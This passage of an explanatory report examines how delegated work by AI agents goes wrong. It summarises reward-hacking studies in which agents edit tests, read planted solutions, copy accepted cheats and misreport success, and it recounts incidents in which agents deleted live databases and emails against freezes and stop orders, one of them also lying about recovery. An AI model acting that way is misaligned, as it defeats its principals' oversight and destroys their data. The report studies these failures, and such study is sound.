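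The experiment covered 1,296 such episodes on six model configurations. In every episode, the reviewer had correctly identified the obstacle. In a second call, a model wrote the handoff in a set style. In a third, a model chose an action based on the handoff, without seeing the full policy.

| Style of handoff | Requirement lost its force | Next agent chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's finding passed on intact | 0% | 0% |
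| Compressed, keeping its structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Plan placed before the obstacle | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Approval left for a later agent to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed over several simulated steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

The researchers then replayed 64 handoffs twice each, and the agent chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. When they restored the order to stop, the missing condition, the person who could approve the action and a safe alternative, the rate fell to zero. Telling the agent to check for approval reduced the rate to 1.6%, but left the handoff just as misleading for anyone else who used it.

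The agent that chose the action had been told to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it. It did roughly what it was told, so the damage happened when the previous agent restated the task. For the company, this is a communication gap, because its rule was clear but did not reach the agent that acted. The percentages show how much harm each style can do, but not how often it occurs in practice, because the researchers chose the styles, invented the tasks and had a model write each multi-step chain in a single response.

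#### Notes about unfinished work

An agent may also fail to pass on something because it has not worked it out yet. Liu (2026) built 56 small text games with hidden rules for *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*. In one game, two lamps show the settings that two dials need, and pressing a button starts a countdown of three moves. Each game's rules fit into 300 characters, and all six models tested scored at least 4.6 out of 5 when they had the rules.

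Liu compared a single agent that played eight rounds and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played one round each. Each agent in the chain received only a 300-character note from the one before. By the end, the chain had typically learned about as much as the single agent had after four rounds. Depending on the model, the chain lost between 19% and 48% of the single agent's gains from experience.

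Two further versions show where the loss arises. These are the scores of GPT-6.1 Sol over the last four rounds, on the ten games where it lost most:

| What each round starts from | Mean score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| a note based on the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| a note based on the full record of all rounds | 3.47 |
| the full record itself | 4.29 |
| the single agent's own memory | 4.24 |

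The total loss is 4.24 − 1.65 = 2.59. Summarising earlier summaries accounts for 1.82 of it and fitting the record into 300 characters for 0.82, while changing the agent makes almost no difference (−0.05). Liu picked these games for their large losses, so the figures for all 56 games better reflect the typical loss. Across all 56, the total loss was 0.64, and writing each note from the full record recovered 0.39 of it.

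Liu told the agents to revise the inherited note, mark what they had verified, or list what they had confirmed and ruled out. These instructions barely helped, and seeing the record helped far more. Some rules become apparent only after several rounds, and the observations that would have revealed them were no longer available. For GPT-6.1 Sol, a fact that was right in one note was right in the next 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time.

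For the person who set the task, this is an execution gap, because the chain as a whole fails to work out something that one agent with the same model could. Liu recommends that the software keep the raw record and write each summary from it, which would make better instructions at the start unnecessary. The games are small and artificial, so the loss may be much larger or smaller in real projects.

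### What users report

Controlled studies can cover only the gaps that researchers thought to create. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked more widely in *Babysitting AI Agents*, analysing 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, mostly about coding, from January 2025 to June 2026. They looked for cases where an agent carried out a task in a way the user did not expect. Using a language model, they found 4,367 posts with at least one such failure and 6,623 failures in all, which they sorted into 23 types in seven groups.

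| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | keeps running without getting anywhere |
| Adherence | 26.8% | disregards an explicit instruction |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | claims to have done something it has not |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | changes things outside the task |
| Social norms | 6.8% | sounds more certain than it should |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | reveals private data |
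| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | passes a check without achieving its purpose |

The most common single type of failure was continuing to run without making progress (15.4%), followed by violating an instruction (13.0%) and departing from an agreed plan (11.5%). Acting on something important without asking made up 4.2%, and asking unnecessarily made up 1.2%.

These groups do not match the three gaps, because users compared the agent's behaviour with their expectations, including those they had not written down. An agent that disregards an explicit instruction has misread it or executed it badly, but an agent that changes extra files may have had no instruction about them. The researchers left out failures of ability, such as a bug the agent could not fix, so the figures are weak evidence of the relative size of execution gaps.

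The shares also don't measure how often each failure happens, since people post about what annoys or surprises them. Mittal and colleagues therefore also surveyed 73 experienced users, 45% of whom worked in software engineering. Only 36 described a specific failure when asked to recall one without prompting. Each participant then read short scenarios illustrating five of the 23 types and said whether they had experienced them. Fifteen of the 17 participants who rated the scenario had seen an agent defer to the user against the evidence, while only 1 of 14 had seen one expose private information. How often participants had experienced each type was almost unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit.

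Participants expected the more serious failures to be harder to notice. For example, they rated bypassing a security control high on seriousness and low on visibility. Principals cannot correct an instruction if they never learn that it failed, so the least visible gaps may last the longest.

The survey asked participants how they would repair each failure, both immediately and in the long run. One participant who had seen an agent exceed its task discarded all the changes and redid the fix by hand. The participant now states the limits of each task and reads the changes before accepting them, instead of trusting the agent's summary. Among people who had experienced a failure, rewriting the instructions was the most common long-term repair, making up 36% of the measures they described. They tended to restrict permissions when an agent had overstepped and to check the work themselves when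 an agent had misreported it.

Rewriting the instructions helps if they left something out. It helps less if the agent disregarded an existing instruction. Restricting the agent's permissions is then more reliable, because permissions limit what it can do however it interprets the text. Checking by hand depends on knowing where to look. Only 4 of 17 participants said they had seen an agent pass a check without achieving its purpose, but others may have missed such cases, because most users take a passed check as a sign that they can stop looking.

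## When AI agents satisfy the check and not the task

When a principal cannot judge work directly, it relies on a check, such as a set of tests, a score or someone's approval. Suppose a shop asks an agent to write a program that calculates delivery charges, and accepts the program if it gives the right charge for five sample orders. The shop wants a program that works for every order, but acceptance depends only on the samples, so in practice the specified objective is to get those five right. A program that only stored the five answers would pass, and the shop would discover the problem when a customer placed a different order.

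Many checks can be passed without doing the task. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three AI models, told to look for ways to pass the checks on 1,860 computing tasks without doing the work, found one for 22% of the tasks. That result shows how often reward hacking is possible, while other experiments measure how often agents do it without being asked.

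### Tests that contradict the task

Passing an ordinary test does not by itself show whether an agent's program is any good. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using programming tasks whose tests conflict with their written descriptions. A language model altered the original tests so that no program could both follow the description and pass. Any pass therefore means that the agent departed from the description.

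Zhong and colleagues made two versions of each of 103 short, difficult problems and 349 repairs to real software projects. In the "one-off" version, a single test requires the wrong answer, for example 3 where the description implies 2. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds another that requires a different answer for the same input. Agents could read and edit the tests, and after each failed submission they learned which tests had failed. Their instructions were to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed.

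GPT-5, which did best of the eight models on the ordinary tasks, passed 76% of the one-off repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones. It cheated on only 2.9% of the short one-off problems. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting repairs and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that treated the tested cases differently from the rest.

Stricter instructions reduced cheating much more on the short problems than on the software repairs. On the short problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated on as many as 92% under looser instructions and on 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop if it found a flawed test. o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. On the software repairs, switching from a looser prompt to the strict one lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

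Letting agents end the run by flagging the task for a human worked better on the repairs. In the main experiment, an agent that stopped to report a flawed test still had turns left to complete, and the software kept returning messages that its submissions had failed. When Zhong and colleagues added the option to flag, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting repairs fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The instructions had already told agents to stop if a test was flawed, so the improvement probably came from allowing them to end the run when they did.

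### Misreading and disregard

An agent that passes a faulty test may have misread its instructions, for instance by assuming that the test is up to date and the description is outdated, as a human programmer sometimes would. Or it may have disregarded its instructions, passing the test even though it understood that the principal wanted the description followed.

In the delivery example, the same useless program could produce any of the three gaps:

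- The shop asks only for a program that passes the five samples. The loss is a specification gap.
- The shop also writes that the program must work for every order, but the agent takes the samples to be the real goal. The loss is a communication gap.
- The agent understands that the program must work for every order and stores the five answers regardless. The loss is an execution gap, because the result falls short under the agent's own reading, even though the agent may have been perfectly able to do better.

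Clearer wording helps an agent that has misread the task, but gives no new information to one that already understands the rule. A rough way to distinguish misreading from disregard is therefore to state the intent more and more explicitly and see how much cheating remains. Most cheating that survives an unmistakable ban is disregard. The drop in cheating is only an upper limit on how much came from misreading, because a firmer rule may also restrain an agent that had understood the softer one.

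Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, ran an experiment of this kind on 89 computing tasks. They put each task's solution and its hidden tests in a folder that the agent could open, and used software to log every access. They then varied one instruction. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent used the planted files.

| Model | No instruction | "Avoid unintended solutions" | "Don't exploit a leak" | "Don't access solutions or tests" | "Don't read this folder" |
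|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

(The column headings paraphrase the instructions.)

The first column is weak evidence of bad faith, because a note in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't explicitly forbid reading them. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the task without them. For the first three models in the table, a clear instruction removed the behaviour almost entirely, so misreading could explain nearly all of it.

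This explanation cannot account for all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's results. The vaguest warning did not help (the rise from 47.7% to 59.8% could be chance), and the model still used the files in 16.3% of runs after an explicit ban on reading them. GLM-5.2 is harder to classify. In one run, its written reasoning included the question of whether the ban on reading the files still allowed running them. The wording leaves room for that interpretation, but the principal could hardly have meant it.

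Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found a similar pattern among 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. A prompt with a detailed prohibition and a warning that cheating meant failure reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but four models cheated more under it.

#### What the models say

Asking an agent is another way to find out whether it understood the rule. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) questioned models that had tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often they acknowledged the action but described it as allowed. That answer could reflect a real misunderstanding or a justification the model produced afterwards, so it does little to show whether the model misread the rule or disregarded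 it.

The reasoning that models write while they work is more informative. AISI found cases in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. The Decoder describes two of these cases. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions before carrying them out, and Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions to them.

Agents also do this in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. Some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests, then quietly disabled them.

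Cases like these are good evidence that an agent disregarded what it was asked to do. But a lack of such reasoning does little to show that the agent misread the request, because the models AISI tested often wrote nothing about the action.

### When a teammate's cheat has been accepted

An agent also learns what the principal wants from what the principal accepts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on how acceptance affects cheating. Before each one, Vaid fixed the sample size, the main outcome, the comparisons, the analysis code and a predicted range of results, which makes it hard to pick a flattering analysis later. The experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it played. About 80% used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

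The agents worked on short problems from ImpossibleBench, each with one faulty test. Their instructions forbade giving special treatment to the tested inputs, and told them to abort and explain if they could not complete the task as written. Of the agents working alone, 7% broke the rule.

Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. The cause was a single sentence in the team instructions, which left the rule unchanged and only explained that the system labels code as accepted if it passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

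Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. To isolate the effect, Vaid also planted records that differed only in the number of accepted cheats. A single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 44% to 96%.

Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. One likely reason is that a rejected cheat still shows how to pass a test that every correct program fails.

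#### Did the agents believe the test?

If the agents copied the cheat because they thought the faulty test was right, telling them about the fault should have stopped them. Vaid added a note to the record admitting that the test was faulty.

| Model | Cheated without the note | Cheated with the note |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 61% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95% | 81% |

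The note cut cheating by about half in two of the models. GPT-5.6 Luna mostly kept cheating, even though both the rule and the fault were visible to it.

Agents that seem to disregard the rule may understand it correctly but infer that the principal does not mean it. In their written reasoning, agents often cited the earlier acceptance as grounds for copying. A new employee who saw managers approve a colleague's shortcut might also conclude that nobody enforces the rule against it. Rewriting the rule would not change this inference as long as the record of accepted work contradicts the rule. The principal would have to stop accepting the cheats, which is why Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents cannot see. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost nothing, although the agents then also did worse on the ordinary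 tasks.

Warnings from honest teammates worked best before the cheat was marked as accepted. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label in the record, and 82% cheated when it was marked as accepted.

It is less clear how far the habit spreads. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was labelled as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

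Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens in working teams. Responses also vary by model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in every one.

### Do more capable agents cheat more?

The theory of limited optimisation gives a reason to expect more capable agents to cheat more, since a stronger search finds exploits that a weaker one misses. In Zhong and colleagues' 2025 tests, the more capable models generally did cheat more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

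More recent figures do not fit a simple trend. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives this example and much of the ranking of models.

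| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon are all among the strongest public models, but Neon's cheating rate is ten times Astra's. A developer's newer models often cheat less than its older ones. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models, at 8.0% to 19.5%, cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are too imprecise to establish the exact order near the top (the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), but errors of that size cannot explain the gap between 4% and 50%.

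AISI also found no clear relationship between capability and attempted cheating among the five models it tested. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the results, gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI thinks the details of training, including alignment training, substantially shape the behaviour. This is compatible with the theory, which assumes an agent that maximises its proxy, because training affects whether an agent tries to do that and capability affects how well it can.

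A model's cheating rate on one test is also a poor predictor of its rate on another. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two tests of reward hacking, ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench but on at most 2% of those in EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 used the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. A low score on Gray Swan's tracker is therefore weak evidence that a model won't cheat on a task that offers a different kind of shortcut.

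A more capable agent can cheat in more ways but has less need to, so greater ability can raise or lower the rate of cheating. Zhong and colleagues saw more cheating on tasks that were easier in their original form, perhaps because an agent has to understand a program quite well to get it past a faulty test. Roth and colleagues saw more on harder tasks, where a ready-made answer saves the most work.

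AISI warns that even if the rate of cheating stays the same, more capable models may cheat in ways that do more damage and are harder to detect. Detection is already unreliable on complicated work. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to spot cheating in records of agents' runs. The models caught 86% to 89% of it on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the software repairs. In one case the models missed, an agent had explained its departure from the task as a way to keep older software working. When a language model counts the cheating, a low rate may partly reflect excuses like this that the model believed. Roth and colleagues' access log avoids that problem, but only for the files they planted.

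## Case studies from AI systems and human organisations

In an experiment, researchers know what they asked for and can log what the agent did. After a real failure, someone has to reconstruct both, often from the account of the person who suffered the loss. The five cases below are documented well enough to attempt this. In three, AI agents deleted data. The other two are the loss of a NASA spacecraft in 1999 and a US job-training programme whose local centres timed their reports to meet targets.

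| | Replit's coding agent | Yue's email agent | Grigorev's coding agent | Mars Climate Orbiter | Job-training centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | a working app, with live data intact | a tidier inbox | a clean-up that left the live site alone | a safe orbit around Mars | lasting gains in skills and pay |
| Specified | no changes during a freeze | suggest deletions, then wait | remove duplicates | thrust data in metric units | a high employment rate among leavers |
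| Agent's reading | unknown | probably missing "wait" | apparently as specified | unknown | as specified |
| What it did | deleted the live database | deleted emails | deleted the live site | supplied data in pound-seconds | reported trainees on favourable dates |
| Cost | data lost for a time | over 200 emails | data lost for a time | the spacecraft | some of the benefit of training |
| Gap | communication or execution | probably communication | execution | probably communication | specification |

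### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using Replit's AI agent to build an app from descriptions in ordinary language. He declared a freeze, during which the agent was to change nothing without his approval. According to SaaStr, he repeated his instructions many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

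Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) and called it unacceptable. Lemkin recovered the data, and Masad promised him a refund, as NDTV reported.

The freeze clearly ruled out deleting a database, so an omission in the instructions does not explain what happened. Either the agent thought the freeze allowed what it was doing, which would be a communication gap, or it understood the freeze and acted anyway, which would be an execution gap.

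The agent's own explanation suggests the second. When Lemkin questioned it, it replied that it had panicked on seeing empty query results and had violated his explicit instructions. But Lemkin was already accusing it of that, and it would probably have apologised whatever had caused the deletion. It also falsely told him that the data could not be restored. The Stack quoted a description of Replit's rollback feature, which covers database changes. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reported Masad's explanation that the agent had no access to the right internal documentation.

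The agent had therefore made a confident claim about a system it knew little about. Its claim about its own earlier state of mind deserves no more trust. Reasoning it wrote before running the commands, or a record of the text it was working from at the time, would be much better evidence.

Most of the damage came from how Replit had set up the app. Testing and live use shared one database, though Lemkin had assumed each had its own. With separate databases, the same command would have destroyed only test data. The three-way split attributes the whole loss to the agent's choice, but the set-up determined how much damage a bad choice could do.

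Replit responded by separating the databases automatically and keeping the agent out of the live one by default. It also announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent but the agent cannot change anything. SaaStr objects that these measures still do not enforce a code freeze.

### An instruction that dropped out

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, used an open-source agent called OpenClaw to sort her email. In February 2026 she used it on her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces her post and describes her screenshots, in which a comment on one of the agent's commands gives a plan to trash everything older than 15 February except emails on a keep list.

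At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, and it kept going. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that it deleted the whole inbox. Deleted email can usually be recovered for a while, so the lasting loss may have been smaller than either account suggests.

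Yue believes that her instruction to wait was lost during compaction, when the software summarises a conversation that has grown too long. If she is right, this is a communication gap, because she had stated the rule clearly but the agent was working without it. It would also be a real-world case of a failure that researchers have produced in experiments on handoffs and long conversations. The agent had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but that inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so the trial did not test whether the summary would keep her instruction.

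Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026) presents this diagnosis as the user's belief and adds that the agent may have reverted to its behaviour in the test inbox. The text of the summary would show whether she is right.

Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent didn't obey the orders to stop that Yue sent after the deletions had begun. The software may have held her messages back until the current run of commands had finished, which would be another communication gap, or the model may have read them and carried on, which would be an execution gap. The screenshots show the agent's commands, but not which messages the model had seen when it ran them.

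### The right task with the wrong facts

The engineer Alexey Grigorev wanted to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, where it would share infrastructure with DataTalks.Club, his online course platform. According to Tom's Hardware, his AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, advised against sharing infrastructure, but he thought separate set-ups were not worth the cost and trouble.

Fortune (2026) reported that a small mistake in setting up a new laptop left the software unable to tell the live system from disposable copies. The agent was supposed to clean up duplicates, but it ran a command in Terraform, a tool that can create or destroy whole systems at once, and erased the live course platform, including its database and recovery snapshots. Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* how he recovered the database and adds that he now pays 10% more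 for hosting.

Here the agent seems to have understood the task but was wrong about which parts were duplicates, so a clearer instruction to delete only the duplicates would have changed nothing. The loss was therefore an execution gap, though not necessarily a sign of poor ability, since the false information came from the principal's own laptop. Checking the live system before deleting would have helped more than better wording.

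In April 2026, a similar accident hit PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that an agent in the coding tool Cursor ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the live database and its backups, and PocketOS lost three months of reservations, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway later recovered the data.

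TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the deletion took nine seconds. Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway's interface carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, and the agent's token gave it access beyond the test environment. If the agent thought the volume was part of that environment, it made the same sort of mistake as Grigorev's.

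### A spacecraft and two units of force

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to study Martian weather. The contractor Lockheed Martin built the spacecraft and monitored it in flight, while NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission and navigated the spacecraft. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the spacecraft's loss to one file.

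The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning flywheels and fired small thrusters to remove excess momentum from the flywheels. Each firing also pushed it slightly off course. Ground software calculated the size of each push for the navigators. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the software delivered pound-seconds, which are 4.45 times as large. The navigation software therefore treated a push of 10 pound-seconds as 10 newton-seconds instead of 44.5.

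The firings were also 10 to 14 times more frequent than the navigators expected. Sunlight pressed unevenly on the spacecraft's single solar panel, and engineers, without telling the navigators, had dropped a daily flip that would have cancelled the effect. The errors added up over nine months. The spacecraft was supposed to pass 226 km above Mars and could have survived as low as 80 km. The board later estimated that its actual altitude was 57 km.

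The specification was correct on this point, but according to a later NASA safety bulletin (2009), neither the programmers nor the testers used it properly. The loss came from a communication gap if the programmers assumed that the navigators wanted pound-seconds, or from an execution gap if they knew the file had to be metric and forgot to convert. The board found that the software team needed more training in how to use the specification and why it mattered, which makes a communication gap more likely but doesn't prove it.

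The navigators had several chances to catch the error:

- For the first four months, other faults made the files unusable, so the navigators estimated the effect of each firing themselves, using emails from the contractor about when it took place.
- Within about a week of starting to use the files in April 1999, they could see that something was wrong with the figures. But they could measure the spacecraft's speed directly only along the line of sight from Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to it.
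- They tried to resolve the discrepancy by email and did not use the project's formal procedure for reporting anomalies.
- The spacecraft's own software calculated the same pushes in the correct units and sent the results to Earth. The navigators did not know this until long after launch.

The last of these checks would have taken very little effort, because the principal already had a second, independent answer to the question it had given its contractor. Comparing the two might have exposed the 4.45-fold error well before the spacecraft reached Mars. A second review, reported by Spaceflight Now, found that JPL had barely overseen Lockheed Martin's work on subsystems, and that investigators repeatedly had to ask who was in charge.

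### Training centres and the date of measurement

In the job-training programme, the agents understood the measure better than its designers did. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, more than 620 local centres in the United States trained disadvantaged people for work. The act required the Department of Labor to judge centres by their return on investment in human capital, which roughly meant how much more people earned than they would have without the training. Courty and Marschke (2003) explain in *Making Government Accountable* that the department used a simpler measure because these gains were slow and expensive to estimate. An experiment that estimated them at just 16 centres took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million.

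The main measure became the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre closed their case. Centres that beat their target received extra money. Under the previous programme, some centres had kept cases open for two or three years after last seeing the trainee, so the department now required centres to close a case after 90 days without training services.

The new rule left the centres with a 90-day window for closing each case. They typically closed a case at once if the trainee had a job when training ended. Otherwise they waited until the trainee found work or the 90 days ran out. Courty and Marschke, in a chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011), report that this timing raised the measured employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%, though both rates were calculated from the same employment histories.

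Centres also chose which year to count their failures in. Suppose a centre has a target of 64% and has closed 100 cases so far. On the last day of the year, it also has 20 unemployed trainees whose 90 days have not run out.

| Employed among the first 100 | Unemployed cases it should close this year | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | all 20 | it has already missed the target, so it clears the way for next year |
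| 66 | 3 | a fourth would take the rate below 64% |
| 80 | all 20 | the rate stays above 64% |

Real centres followed this pattern. They closed unemployed trainees' cases sooner when they were either far above or far below the target.

Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, tested whether this manipulation of timing was harmless bookkeeping and concluded that it did damage. Training raised earnings less at the centres that manipulated timing most, and less for people who trained in June, the last month of the programme year, when centres were more likely to cut training short. Courty and Marschke infer that managing the timing took staff time away from training. Poor management could also explain the difference between centres, since a badly run centre might both train people poorly and rely more on timing to reach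 its target, but it does not explain the June result as easily.

The evidence for a specification gap is strong, because the centres did almost exactly what would maximise the stated measure. The extra money depended on that measure, although one could argue that the act was also part of the specification, in which case the centres ignored half of what they had been told.

In 1990 the department switched to measuring employment over the three months after a case closed. Courty and Marschke surveyed staff at the centres from the earlier experiment. Of the 11 administrators who answered this part of the survey, nine reported that case managers had begun to monitor trainees until the three months were up. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothing in that period, and case managers pressed employers to keep trainees on. Contact stopped after the third month. Some of this may have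 helped trainees stay in work. The answers rely on memory and come from few people, so they are better evidence of how centres could respond to the new measure than of how much it changed the programme's results.

### Why the cases cannot be counted

The AI cases don't show how often agents do such things. The security company Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which AI agents caused harm with no attacker involved, but nobody has published the number of delegated tasks they came from. The rate would be about one in 5,300 for a million tasks and one in 5.3 million for a billion. Many victims also never report what happened.

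The cases that become public are also unusual. All three AI agents here deleted something, and their owners, who write about their work online, noticed quickly. If an agent put a wrong figure in a report, the error might never be discovered. In October 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reported that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality series. Such accidents still happen, but a new report doesn't show whether they are becoming more or less common per task.

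The training study is different because Courty and Marschke had records of many trainees and could measure how much timing changed the results. But their figure applies to one programme under one set of rules, and does not measure how often other organisations manipulate their targets.

### When instructions conflicted

Human and AI agents sometimes behaved alike when given two instructions they could not both follow. The training centres were required by law to provide skills, but their award depended on employment, and they pursued the award. Lemkin's agent was under a freeze, but it acted in response to an app that appeared to be broken. Yue ordered her agent to stop in the middle of a clean-up, but it continued. In each case the agent pursued the more immediate goal over the rule that should have limited it, although only the centres are known to have understood both.

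The Mars navigators faced a conflict between caution and the schedule. About an hour before the spacecraft was due to enter orbit, they calculated that it could come as low as 110 km. The team had discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise it but had never prepared or tested one, and the sequence for entering orbit took priority. Unlike Lemkin's and Yue's agents, the navigators had noticed a problem and reported it, though too informally for anyone to act. The board recommended that staff on NASA's next Mars mission push their concerns up the organisation until someone resolved them. Claude Code also raised a concern when it advised Grigorev not to share infrastructure. He overruled it, as he was entitled to, and it carried on.

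The Department of Labor could influence the centres by changing what it paid for. Lemkin could not influence his agent through payment, so he needed a system that would block the command.

The department also had years to discover what the centres were doing and revise the rules, while Yue had a few minutes and Crane had nine seconds. A principal can manage a slow agent by noticing trouble and stepping in, but with a fast one it has to set the limits before the work starts.

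These cases involve very different tasks and are on record because something went wrong, so they cannot show whether people or AI agents are more likely to follow a rule that interferes with their task.

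## How much to specify, when to ask and when to keep the task

A principal that has to set limits before the work starts must decide which ones are worth the effort of writing down. Whether the agent should ask a question, and whether the principal should delegate the task at all, also depend on whether the benefit justifies the effort.

### What to put in writing

In economists' usual models, writing a contract costs nothing. In *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts*, Battigalli and Maggi (2002) include the cost of describing situations and actions, and find that the best contract may leave things out in two ways. It can be rigid, requiring the agent to do the same thing in situations that call for different actions, or it can leave the agent discretion by not mentioning a task.

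In Battigalli and Maggi (2000), *Contracting over Time when Writing is Costly*, the example is an airport guard who should search a bag if and only if it is red. Describing an event or an action costs c. The principal can choose between:

- a contingent clause ("search the bag if and only if it is red"), which costs 2c and always produces the right action;
- a rigid clause ("search the bag"), which costs c and is right only when the bag is red;
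- no clause, which costs nothing, but the guard then does the wrong thing every time, because the model assumes that the guard's interests always conflict with the principal's.

Suppose the principal writes the contract before anyone sees the bag. Let p be the probability that the bag is red and s the value of the right action minus the guard's effort. The options are worth s − 2c, ps − c and 0. The table uses c = 4 and p = 0.8.

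| Value of the right action (s) | Contingent clause | Rigid clause | No clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −5 | −1.6 | **0** |
| 15 | 7 | **8** | 0 |
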